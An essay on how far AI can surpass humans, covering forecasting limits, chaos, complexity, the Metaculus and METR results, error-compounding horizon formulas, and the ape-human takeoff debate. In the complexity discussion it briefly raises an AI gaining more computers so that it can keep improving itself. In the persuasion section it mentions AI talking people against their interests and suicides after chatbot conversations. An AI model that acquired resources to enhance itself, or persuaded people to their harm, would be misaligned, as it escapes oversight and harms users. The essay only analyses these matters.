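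A bigger problem for the argument is that the "true" probability depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose everybody gives a set of events a probability of 0.7, but half of them have a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.5. Somebody who learns to tell them apart has an expected score of 0.09 on the first half and 0.25 on the second. Her average is 0.17, which beats the 0.21 that seemed to be the best possible score. She might have done it by getting new data, such as a private poll, or by noticing something in old data that everyone else had missed. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, stresses the need for new data, saying that a smarter reasoner fills in the gaps between known facts faster and better but doesn't produce new facts.

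When human performance stops improving, people may have reached the lowest possible error or only their own limit, and their scores alone don't show which. For example, according to *AI is not normal technology*, accuracy in predicting protein structure had plateaued at about 40% before AlphaFold reached about 90%. Taking that plateau as a sign of irreducible error would have been a serious mistake.

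### Chaos

Prediction can be limited even when nothing is random. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. Suppose that errors double every two days. If the first measurement is off by $e$, and a forecast becomes useless once it is off by $E$, the forecast lasts for

$$T = 2 \log_2 \frac{E}{e} \text{ days}$$

Measuring a thousand times more accurately makes $e$ a thousand times smaller. Since a thousand is about ten doublings, this adds about 20 days. Another 20 days would require measurements a thousand times more accurate again. More intelligence could improve the model that turns measurements into forecasts, but once the model is good, a perfect one would add almost nothing.

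The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* puts the limit for weather forecasts at about 15 days, after which they become random. In the real atmosphere, better measurement would extend forecasts by less than the formula implies, because very small disturbances grow much faster than large ones.

Chaos limits how accurate weather forecasts can be, but people can't reach that limit unaided. The good forecasts come from supercomputers, and someone with only a barometer and a view of the sky does far worse. Some features of a chaotic system can also still be predictable. July in London will almost certainly be warmer than January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a given day next July.

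### Problems that grow too fast

A problem can also be fully determined and still take too long to solve. If the time needed to solve it doubles with each unit of size, a thousand times as much computing power raises the largest size that can be solved by only about ten units. The writer Ramez Naam argued that AI won't rapidly make itself far more intelligent, because the work needed to solve some problems grows faster than their size. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports his example of computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard, because even the fastest and least accurate methods need four times the work for a molecule twice as large.

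Naam thought that designing minds is probably similar. He wrote that if the difficulty grows with the square of the target intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure seems to come from a square root. With twice the team's ability, the AI could design one about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, and 1.4 is 70% of 2. In a later post, he used a reader's spreadsheet to show that growth in intelligence levels off under almost any assumption that makes each step harder than the last.

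Gwern Branwen replies that the 70% can't be literally right, since the AI could simply copy itself and get a mind 100% as intelligent. He also points out that the spreadsheet keeps the amount of computation fixed. If each doubling of intelligence needs more computation than the one before, an AI that can get more computers can still go on improving. He then fills in the steps that a general argument from complexity would need:

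1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve belong to the hard classes in complexity theory.
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. So the best agent will solve only slightly larger ones than other agents can.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will have only small long-term consequences.
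7. If each AI has small consequences, all AIs together do too.
8. So AI will have only small consequences in total.

Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows but finds each of the first five steps questionable or false. Much of his reply concerns what complexity theory proves. Its results usually apply to methods that always find the exact best answer, even in the worst case, and people and machines rarely need such a method.

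His main example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. With only 20 cities there are about 60 million billion round trips. But programs have found the exact shortest route for lists of up to 85,900 cities, because realistic lists have patterns that make most routes easy to rule out. By 2007 a program had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible, or less than five extra kilometres on a trip of 10,000.

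Planning problems show the same difference between worst cases and typical ones. A computer can translate one into yes-or-no variables with conditions on them, and in the worst case every known method takes exponentially longer as variables are added. Branwen cites a planning program by the computer scientist Jussi Rintanen that handled a case with almost 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds, not counting translation.

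Another way to get around such a limit is to change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, so the owner paints lines or sticks barcodes on the floor to guide it. Branwen applies the same idea to chaos, quoting a line usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones. For example, engineers design some fighter aircraft to be unstable. Nobody could predict for long where such a plane would go by itself, but a computer keeps it steady with many small corrections every second. This works only where somebody can measure and push the system often enough, which would be much harder with a hurricane.

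Branwen also finds a counterexample in an argument by Nathan Myhrvold, a former head of technology at Microsoft. Myhrvold thought some mathematical problems were hard enough to leave people plenty of work that machines couldn't do, but in the same passage he mentioned that machines had become superhuman at chess and Go. Go, at least, belongs to one of the hardest classes of such problems, and machines still far surpassed the best human players. Even when a problem is too hard for anyone to solve perfectly, there can be a lot of room to do better than people.

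Some of the route figures do support a ceiling, though. If a program's route is already within 0.05% of the shortest possible, no future intelligence can shorten it by more than 0.05%. Computers have come close to the ceiling on this task even though it is, in theory, a hard problem. A problem's intractability is therefore a poor guide to how much room for improvement is left.

### A test of the prediction about forecasting

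Narayanan and Kapoor made their claim testable by predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They did not say how much to allow for well-known minor human failings, such as giving probabilities that are too high or too low.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a close test of this in the first months of 2026. It had 173 AI bots forecast on 297 questions, and a team of ten professional human forecasters answer 99 of the same questions. The bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus formed a bot team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions, and combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It then compared the teams with a score that is zero if they do equally well and negative if the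 people do better. In the previous tournament, in the second quarter of 2025, the people had won easily:

| Questions | Bot team's score, second quarter of 2025 | Bot team's score, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | −20.03 | −1.25 |
| Yes-or-no | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 |

The 95% confidence interval for the 2026 total runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the test didn't show which team was better, and the results for single types of question are even noisier. The people did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every individual bot. The test fits the prediction's terms fairly well because it used a trained human team and included questions on elections and geopolitics, though it also covered sports and technology. The AI team didn't outperform the people,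 so the test didn't refute the prediction.

In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and bots. The Hindustan Times reports that AIs also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, who forecast things like the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AIs took the top two places. One man in Texas, Jeffrey Liang, built the winning bot, and he says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

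The Cup is a weaker test of the prediction than it might seem. The people who enter aren't necessarily the best in the world, and they compete as individuals. Entrants also earn the most points by being closest to the right answer for longest, which favours a bot that can keep updating its forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* shows how much an entrant's rank depends on answering most of the questions. In the Spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130, but also 33rd out of the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such placings to exhibition results.

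In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Its earlier extrapolation, cited in *AI is not normal technology*, had put parity in mid-2027, about a year later. As worded, though, the prediction that AI won't do much better than people at forecasting is compatible with parity.

If people's forecasts have little avoidable error left, AI should improve quickly up to about the human level and then slow down sharply. Otherwise, the bot team should soon win by a clear margin. Results up to September 2026 don't show which is true, because AI reached the human level only that year. There are already some signs that individual forecasters can be improved on. In the Metaculus test, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The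 difference is within the noise, but if it is real, the single bot still had avoidable error, because averaging can't help a forecaster that has none.

Skilled people also differ a lot. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters, the best in the field, could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. So regular forecasters were well short of what was possible, and it would be a coincidence if the superforecasters had reached the limit. One of the developers behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but this was the sixth-best return in the market's history, and a result picked from so many bettors is weak evidence of skill.

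AI may also not match the best human forecasters on every kind of question. Policymakers often want to know how a decision would change the chances of something else, such as how defunding the police would affect crime. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the experts consulted for it thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these conditional forecasts.

Even if forecasts couldn't get any more accurate, people could still get many more of them. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, whereas the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A company could buy forecasts for thousands of small decisions that weren't worth the expense before.

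### The prediction about persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, a condition they consider critical. They discuss an evaluation of AI models in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to the AI, so they had nothing at stake. In other tests, people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, but many people donate to charity anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such tests don't necessarily show whether AI could talk anyone into something dangerous.

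*AI is not normal technology* says that the prediction is already failing. It cites a 2025 study in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than people in one-on-one debates when it had personal information about its opponent. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already set aside evidence of this kind. The reply also mentions people who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. These cases involve the gravest harm to a person's interests, but they don't show whether AI is more persuasive than people, who have also talked others into terrible things.

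None of this evidence tests the prediction as worded. A proper test would compare AI with experienced persuaders, preferably working in teams and with simple tools, and ask listeners to do something that would clearly leave them worse off. Requests for donations come closer to this than debates do, but people who have come to care about a cause may be glad they gave.

Even so, a contest over donations could count against the idea behind the prediction. If an AI could raise far more money than professional fundraisers, the fundraisers couldn't be near the limit of what persuasion can do. Narayanan and Kapoor would then need to explain why human persuaders are close to the limit when a request goes against the listener's interests but far from it when the request is for a donation. They might say that people resist much harder when they have more to lose. This is plausible, although fraudsters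 do talk people out of their savings. A direct test of the prediction will be difficult to run, since researchers can't ethically try to persuade volunteers to harm themselves.

### Where the ceiling is close

In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, like the essay, Narayanan distinguishes three limits on human ability. The limit in chess is computational, and machines win easily. He gives writing as an example of an intrinsic limit and medical research as an example of a limit on knowledge. He argues that most tasks aren't like chess.

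A limit on what anyone can know is often temporary. A doctor and an AI with the same inconclusive trial data may be equally unable to say whether a drug works, but the AI could suggest a better trial for somebody to run. The new data would let both of them judge the drug better, though the trial may take years however clever its designer is.

Among the cases here, people seem closest to the best possible performance where chance decides much of the outcome and forecasters already have most of the useful information, as with a close election a week away. They are also close where somebody can prove that an answer is nearly perfect, as with the salesman's route. Proving theorems, predicting protein structures and playing Go have turned out to be tasks on which it is possible to do much better than people. The evidence here doesn't settle how much improvement is possible in persuading people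 against their own interests, and nobody knows how to measure it for choosing a restaurant.

A ceiling in one of these groups is little evidence of a ceiling in the others, because it comes from the task, not the mind attempting it. No amount of intelligence will predict a fair coin toss better than chance, but that doesn't make a proof any harder to find. An agent can also switch tasks. For example, a campaign that can't forecast a close election any better can put its effort into winning more votes.

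People are also likely to overlook the tasks with the most room for improvement, since they mostly think of tasks they already do. Branwen illustrates this with a story about two worms in a manure pile, each with 302 neurons, discussing whether a creature with far more neurons could achieve anything significant. The sceptical worm argues that finding the best way through a maze gets exponentially harder as mazes grow, so a bigger brain would use enormous resources to solve worms' problems only slightly better. The worm may well be right about mazes, but it doesn't consider tasks that worms can't do. A week later, the farm's owner sells the land to a property developer, who flattens the pile to build townhouses.

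## Why small gains in accuracy can lengthen tasks many times over

If people already do something right 99% of the time, no machine can beat them by more than one percentage point. Even so small a gain can matter a great deal when the task is one step in a longer job. Someone who copies each number correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of copying 100 numbers without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance is 90%.

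### The horizon formula

Suppose that a job has many steps, that each step goes right with probability $p$, and that a single mistake ruins the job. The chance of getting through $t$ steps is then $p^t$. The horizon length $H_s$ is the number of steps at which this chance has fallen to a chosen success rate $s$. Setting $p^{H_s} = s$ and taking logarithms gives

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Gain over the row above | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
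|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 0.009 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Each gain in accuracy is a tenth the size of the one before, yet each makes the horizon about ten times longer. When $p$ is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon, no matter how rare errors already are.

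In 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used this kind of reasoning to argue against language models, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". He argued that if errors compound, long outputs will almost certainly go wrong. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) reverse the argument by calculating how accurate a model must be for its horizon to keep doubling. To have a 50% chance of completing 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, a model needs an accuracy per step of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Each doubling requires a smaller gain in accuracy, from 21 points for the first to 4 for the last. They conclude that tests made up of short questions can make progress look slower than it is.

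The formula doesn't account for the resources needed to improve accuracy. If each tenfold increase in computing power halves the error rate, the horizon only doubles each time, so returns to computing power still diminish. And if something such as vague instructions keeps the error rate from falling below 5%, the 50% horizon never gets past 13 steps.

It also assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that the steps are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. All three assumptions fail for real AI systems, and each failure affects the horizon differently.

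### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested how long a model can keep carrying out a plan when it is given both the plan and the knowledge it needs. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Since the words served as the plan and the dictionary contained all the knowledge required, the model could fail only at execution.

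They tested two families of open models, Qwen3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, the largest Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model's chance would not fall to 50% until about turn 69, so the largest Qwen3's accuracy must have dropped along the way.

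Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, although most had performed nearly equally at the start. The improvement with size didn't seem to diminish, but Sinha and colleagues declined to derive a law from it because they had at most four sizes per family. These results are fairly good evidence that a test of single steps can hide large differences between models.

To find out why accuracy fell, they rewrote the record of the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes may be another mistake. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free record, but still did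 worse when the record contained errors.

Self-conditioning can't shorten the horizon in the formula, because the formula counts a job as failed at the first error, before there is any error to imitate. It matters for jobs that can survive a mistake, since it makes recovery less likely. Sinha and colleagues examined labelled failures of AI agents on three more realistic tests and estimated that between 20% and 48% of them looked like self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

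If accuracy falls simply because the record grows longer, the horizon shortens, and further gains in accuracy can do less to lengthen it. Suppose the error rate is 0.1% on the first step, 0.2% on the second and so on. The 50% horizon is then 37 steps, compared with 693 at a constant 0.1%. Making every error ten times rarer multiplies the horizon by only about three.

Reasoning before answering helped a lot. Qwen3 models trained to think first kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, possibly because they didn't look back at those answers. Asking models to recheck their totals worked less well, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking. Taking a majority vote over several answers from the same model barely helped. Voting works when errors are independent, but a model's errors on the same question are often alike.

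Sinha and colleagues then gave the leading models of the time many words in a single turn and searched for the largest number they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even very large models couldn't get past six. With reasoning, the differences were enormous. The last column uses the formula to work out the error rate that each result would imply:

| Model (tested in 2025) | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied errors per step |
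|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

On these figures, GPT-5 is 99.99% accurate per step and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99.81%. Few ordinary tests could detect a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point, but here it lets GPT-5 complete a task 18 times longer.

The task is artificial, and a spreadsheet would add up the numbers perfectly. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on the task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. The scores date from September 2025, and more capable models have since succeeded all four. The best evidence on whether horizons have kept growing comes from software work.

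### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a person would need to complete it. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model relating its success rate to the time people needed. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve gives a 50% success rate.

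A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model works for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could share the work. By that standard, adding 2,176 numbers isn't a long task.

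| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The first four rows come from an update that METR (2026) published in January, before correcting a mistake in its calculations in March. The last row comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). In the January update, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

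The exact speed of growth depends on the choice of tasks. When METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228 and moved to different testing software, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such changes in the horizons mainly to the new tasks and random noise, and only a small part to the software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond software tasks to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential growth there, though the horizons themselves differed greatly in length.

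In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, an evaluator needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and few were left for the best models. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. This shortage is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide. Lee, who quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it", concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical accident.

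METR responded on 20 November 2026 with a new set of tasks, including far longer and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published that day, reported on the latest public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

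Even when horizons are measured well, a tenfold increase doesn't always represent the same improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the rapid early growth in horizons may have come from passing through this range, where difficulty barely rises.

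### Horizons at higher reliability

A model that fails half the time is of limited use to somebody who can't check its work. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) works out what the horizon formula implies for higher success rates. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human, its 50% horizon is like the half-life of a radioactive atom. The 80% horizon is then about a third as long, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

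The measured drop in task length is steeper. METR's original figures for GPT-5, cited in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, a factor of 5.5 where the formula gives 3.1.

So GPT-5 fails more often on short tasks than a constant risk would imply, and less often on very long ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that later analyses found the same pattern in other models, and that Ord changed his mind in 2026. He now thinks an agent's risk of failing declines as a task goes on.

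But differences between tasks could produce the same pattern even if the risk within each task were constant. Suppose a model fails at 0.1% of steps in half its tasks and at 10% of steps in the other half. It fails at about 5% of first steps. By step 100, it has failed nearly all the tasks of the second kind, so its failure rate on the tasks still running is close to 0.1%. The model seems to improve as it goes along, though it hasn't changed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that time-horizon curves alone can't separate these explanations, and that doing so requires repeated runs of the same task.

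Differences between tasks clearly account for some of it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The formula assumes that each step carries a small, independent risk of failure, which fits at most the last group. GPT-5 probably lacks some ability required for the tasks it always fails, so making fewer slips wouldn't help.

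Companies' own data show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates how often coding agents complete the company's research tasks by themselves. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Under the formula, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, which would have made the October rate for the longer tasks 21% instead of 35%. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

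By October, the agents completed the longer tasks more often than they had completed the shorter ones in March. This growth was rapid, but the success rates were still below one half. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that at 80% reliability the models manage tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview about 4 hours at the same reliability. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied.

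Some of this gap is a matter of definition. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert might be up to ten times faster. METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Still, his figures are a good reason not to assume that a company can safely hand over a job of many hours to a model with a horizon that long.

### When an all-or-nothing score makes progress look sudden

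An earlier dispute about AI involved the same calculation. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed abilities they called emergent because larger language models had them and small ones didn't. On some arithmetic problems, for instance, models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply. Many people took this to mean that further growth could bring new abilities without warning.

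Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps often came from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer has 20 digits and earns a point only if all are right. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time scores 1%. At 90% it scores 12%, at 95% it scores 36%, and at 99% it scores 82%. Someone who sees only the scores would think the ability appeared suddenly, though accuracy per digit rose steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, many of the jumps became smooth curves. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition models just by choosing a strict scoring rule.

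Their result means that a jump in an all-or-nothing score is poor evidence of a jump inside the model, and that a finer measure might have given some warning of it. They didn't claim that a model can never gain an ability suddenly. The jump in the score can also still matter, because if somebody needs all 20 digits to be right, the all-or-nothing score is the one that describes how useful the model is to them.

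### When one mistake ruins the job

Small gains in accuracy can have very large effects when a single error can ruin the whole task. A mathematical proof with one false step isn't a proof, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit may go to a stranger. A burglar who sets off the alarm in the last room is no better off than one who set it off in the first. But a draft report with one weak paragraph is still nearly as useful as a perfect one, so its value rises roughly in line with its quality.

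Much work falls in between, because people can find and fix mistakes. If an agent fixes 90% of its own errors before they do damage, its effective error rate is ten times lower and its horizon about ten times longer. Kwa and colleagues thought that models' growing ability to adapt to their mistakes was a main cause of METR's trend. METR's tasks leave room for such corrections. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the benchmark, points out that by METR's own account very few of the tasks penalize mistakes heavily. Growth in METR's horizons is therefore only indirect evidence about jobs where one mistake means failure.

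Outside checks can make accuracy matter far less. Suppose that a job has 1,000 steps, and that somebody who finds an error has to redo everything since the last check. The table shows how many steps the job takes on average, including the repeats:

| Accuracy per step | One check at the end | A check every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 23 million | 2,730 |
| 99.9% | 2,720 | 1,110 |

If the work is checked only once, at the end, the less accurate worker needs about 8,500 times as many steps as the more accurate one. With frequent checks, the same gain in accuracy saves only a bit more than half the work. So the steep curve in the formula applies to jobs where checking is slow, expensive or impossible. A company that can test its software every few minutes gains much less from an extra nine of accuracy than one that has to wait a year to learn whether its research project was a good idea.

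Developers may find the extra accuracy hardest to achieve in the jobs where it is most valuable. Newsroom America attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and notes that the method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. If so, horizons could keep doubling on tasks that a computer can score but grow much more slowly on tasks such as choosing a research direction.

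## What the gap between humans and other apes shows

Humans and chimpanzees are the standard example of a modest difference between minds having an enormous effect. Their ancestors separated about seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same main parts. Yet there are more than eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, whose survival depends on what people do with their forests. If such a small change in brains made so much difference, a small improvement on human intelligence might too.

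### The argument from human ancestors

The argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Human brains differ only modestly from those of other apes.
2. Humans have had a vastly greater effect on the world than other apes.
3. The difference in brains caused the difference in effect.
4. So a modest gain in intelligence once brought an enormous gain in impact.
5. So a modest gain beyond the human level could do the same.

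The argument works even if intelligence rose smoothly. AI Impacts points out that the jump may have been only in the returns to intelligence. The argument is therefore about how impact changes as intelligence increases.

Anatomy supports the first premise. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that chimpanzees and people both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and that people have no special engineering module that would explain how they reached the Moon. Some of the wiring differs and people have a more developed prefrontal cortex, but the main visible difference is size.

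Brain size can't be the whole explanation, though. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a person's, and Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours. Scott Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees also brought roughly four times as many neurons but made little difference. So if the impact curve is steep, it is steep only in places. Knowing that one steep part lies between apes and humans doesn't tell us whether there is another, or where it would be.

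AI models have already grown by far more than brains did. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4, released four years later, had 1.8 trillion, according to an unofficial estimate cited on the *If Anyone Builds It* website. That growth is equivalent to repeating the proportional increase in brain size from chimpanzees to humans five or six times. The models became much more useful, but none of those steps changed the world as much as the arrival of humans did. Parameters aren't neurons, so this is only weak evidence against a steep curve. AI Impacts adds that if more hardware brought disproportionate gains, developers would probably already be using huge amounts of it, which would leave less room for a sudden jump later.

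The second premise is true today but was much less true for most of human existence. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, farming about 12,000 and writing 5,000 or 6,000. Early people used fire and spread over most of the planet, so the writer David Chapman exaggerates when he says, as quoted in the discussion of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. But people with brains much like ours lived without farms for about 96% of our species' history. People in six places then took up farming independently, which suggests that they had long been able to farm and that something, perhaps the climate, had stopped them.

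This is a problem for the third premise. Human impact has grown enormously over the last 12,000 years, with little or no change in brains, so something besides brains must account for most of that growth. Other animals don't suggest a general rule that brains bring dominance either, so the argument relies on the single case of humans. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees are surely smarter than the leopards they live alongside, but leopards still kill them fairly often.

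Even so, no other ape has built a city in the same 300,000 years, and no chimpanzee raised among people has learned algebra. Something about human brains was necessary for both, even if it took a long time to have much effect.

### What natural selection favoured

Christiano, who expects AI's effects to grow without an abrupt jump, argues in an influential reply that chimpanzees didn't evolve under much pressure to make technology, do science or pass on knowledge. They may therefore have been a few simple changes away from being far better at those things, without those changes spreading. Once such skills began to help individuals have more surviving children, selection could improve them quickly. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start, so they should adopt simple, useful changes as they go, which would make progress in usefulness smoother.

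Alexander compares chimpanzees to a company that keeps designing better products but has never set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions overnight. Only a company that had neglected profit for years could see a jump like that.

Christiano also explains why selection would neglect something as valuable as passing on knowledge. It can help a whole group for many generations, but selection mainly favours traits that help individuals and their relatives. An ape that teaches a neighbour to crack nuts loses some time and gains very little. Selection also cannot favour a trait because it will be useful in ten thousand years.

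Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that chimpanzees aren't useful because their intelligence isn't general. No animal could have evolved separate abilities for the physics, chemistry and metallurgy needed to build a nuclear plant. People built one with brains that had evolved for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other. He infers that a fairly small change to a brain can make a huge range of tasks possible at once, regardless of which tasks selection favoured. But he accepts that the curve should look somewhat different when developers deliberately aim for generality.

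Yudkowsky's answer shows that such minds are possible, but it doesn't rule out useful levels of intelligence between theirs and a chimpanzee's. Alexander notes that one intermediate species, *Homo erectus*, probably had some language and reached most of the Old World, although it was less dominant than modern humans. Because the intermediate species died out, the gap between living species makes the evolution of human intelligence look more abrupt than it was.

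If AI followed the same path, the change would still be alarmingly fast. Seven million years is 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals became common, and 1.4% of AI's history, which Alexander dates from 1955, is about one year. He calls the comparison forced, and says in the end that Christiano convinced him not to put much weight on the chimpanzee example.

### Ngo's two questions

The AI researcher Richard Ngo examines Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gives about a 50% chance that simple changes to chimpanzees, or to other animals, would have made them much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. If the reply depends on both, and they are independent, it has a 15% chance of succeeding.

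On the first question, Ngo considers three reasons why other animals have so little culture, and gives a probability for each. Language, imitation and teaching may not be much use to an animal until its memory, reasoning and social skills are nearly human (40%). They may be useful, but selection may not have favoured them directly (45%). Or they may be too complicated for such an animal to evolve (15%). Christiano's reply fits best with the second reason. If culture only becomes useful near the human level, the jump came from the nature of intelligence, and AI might make a similar jump.

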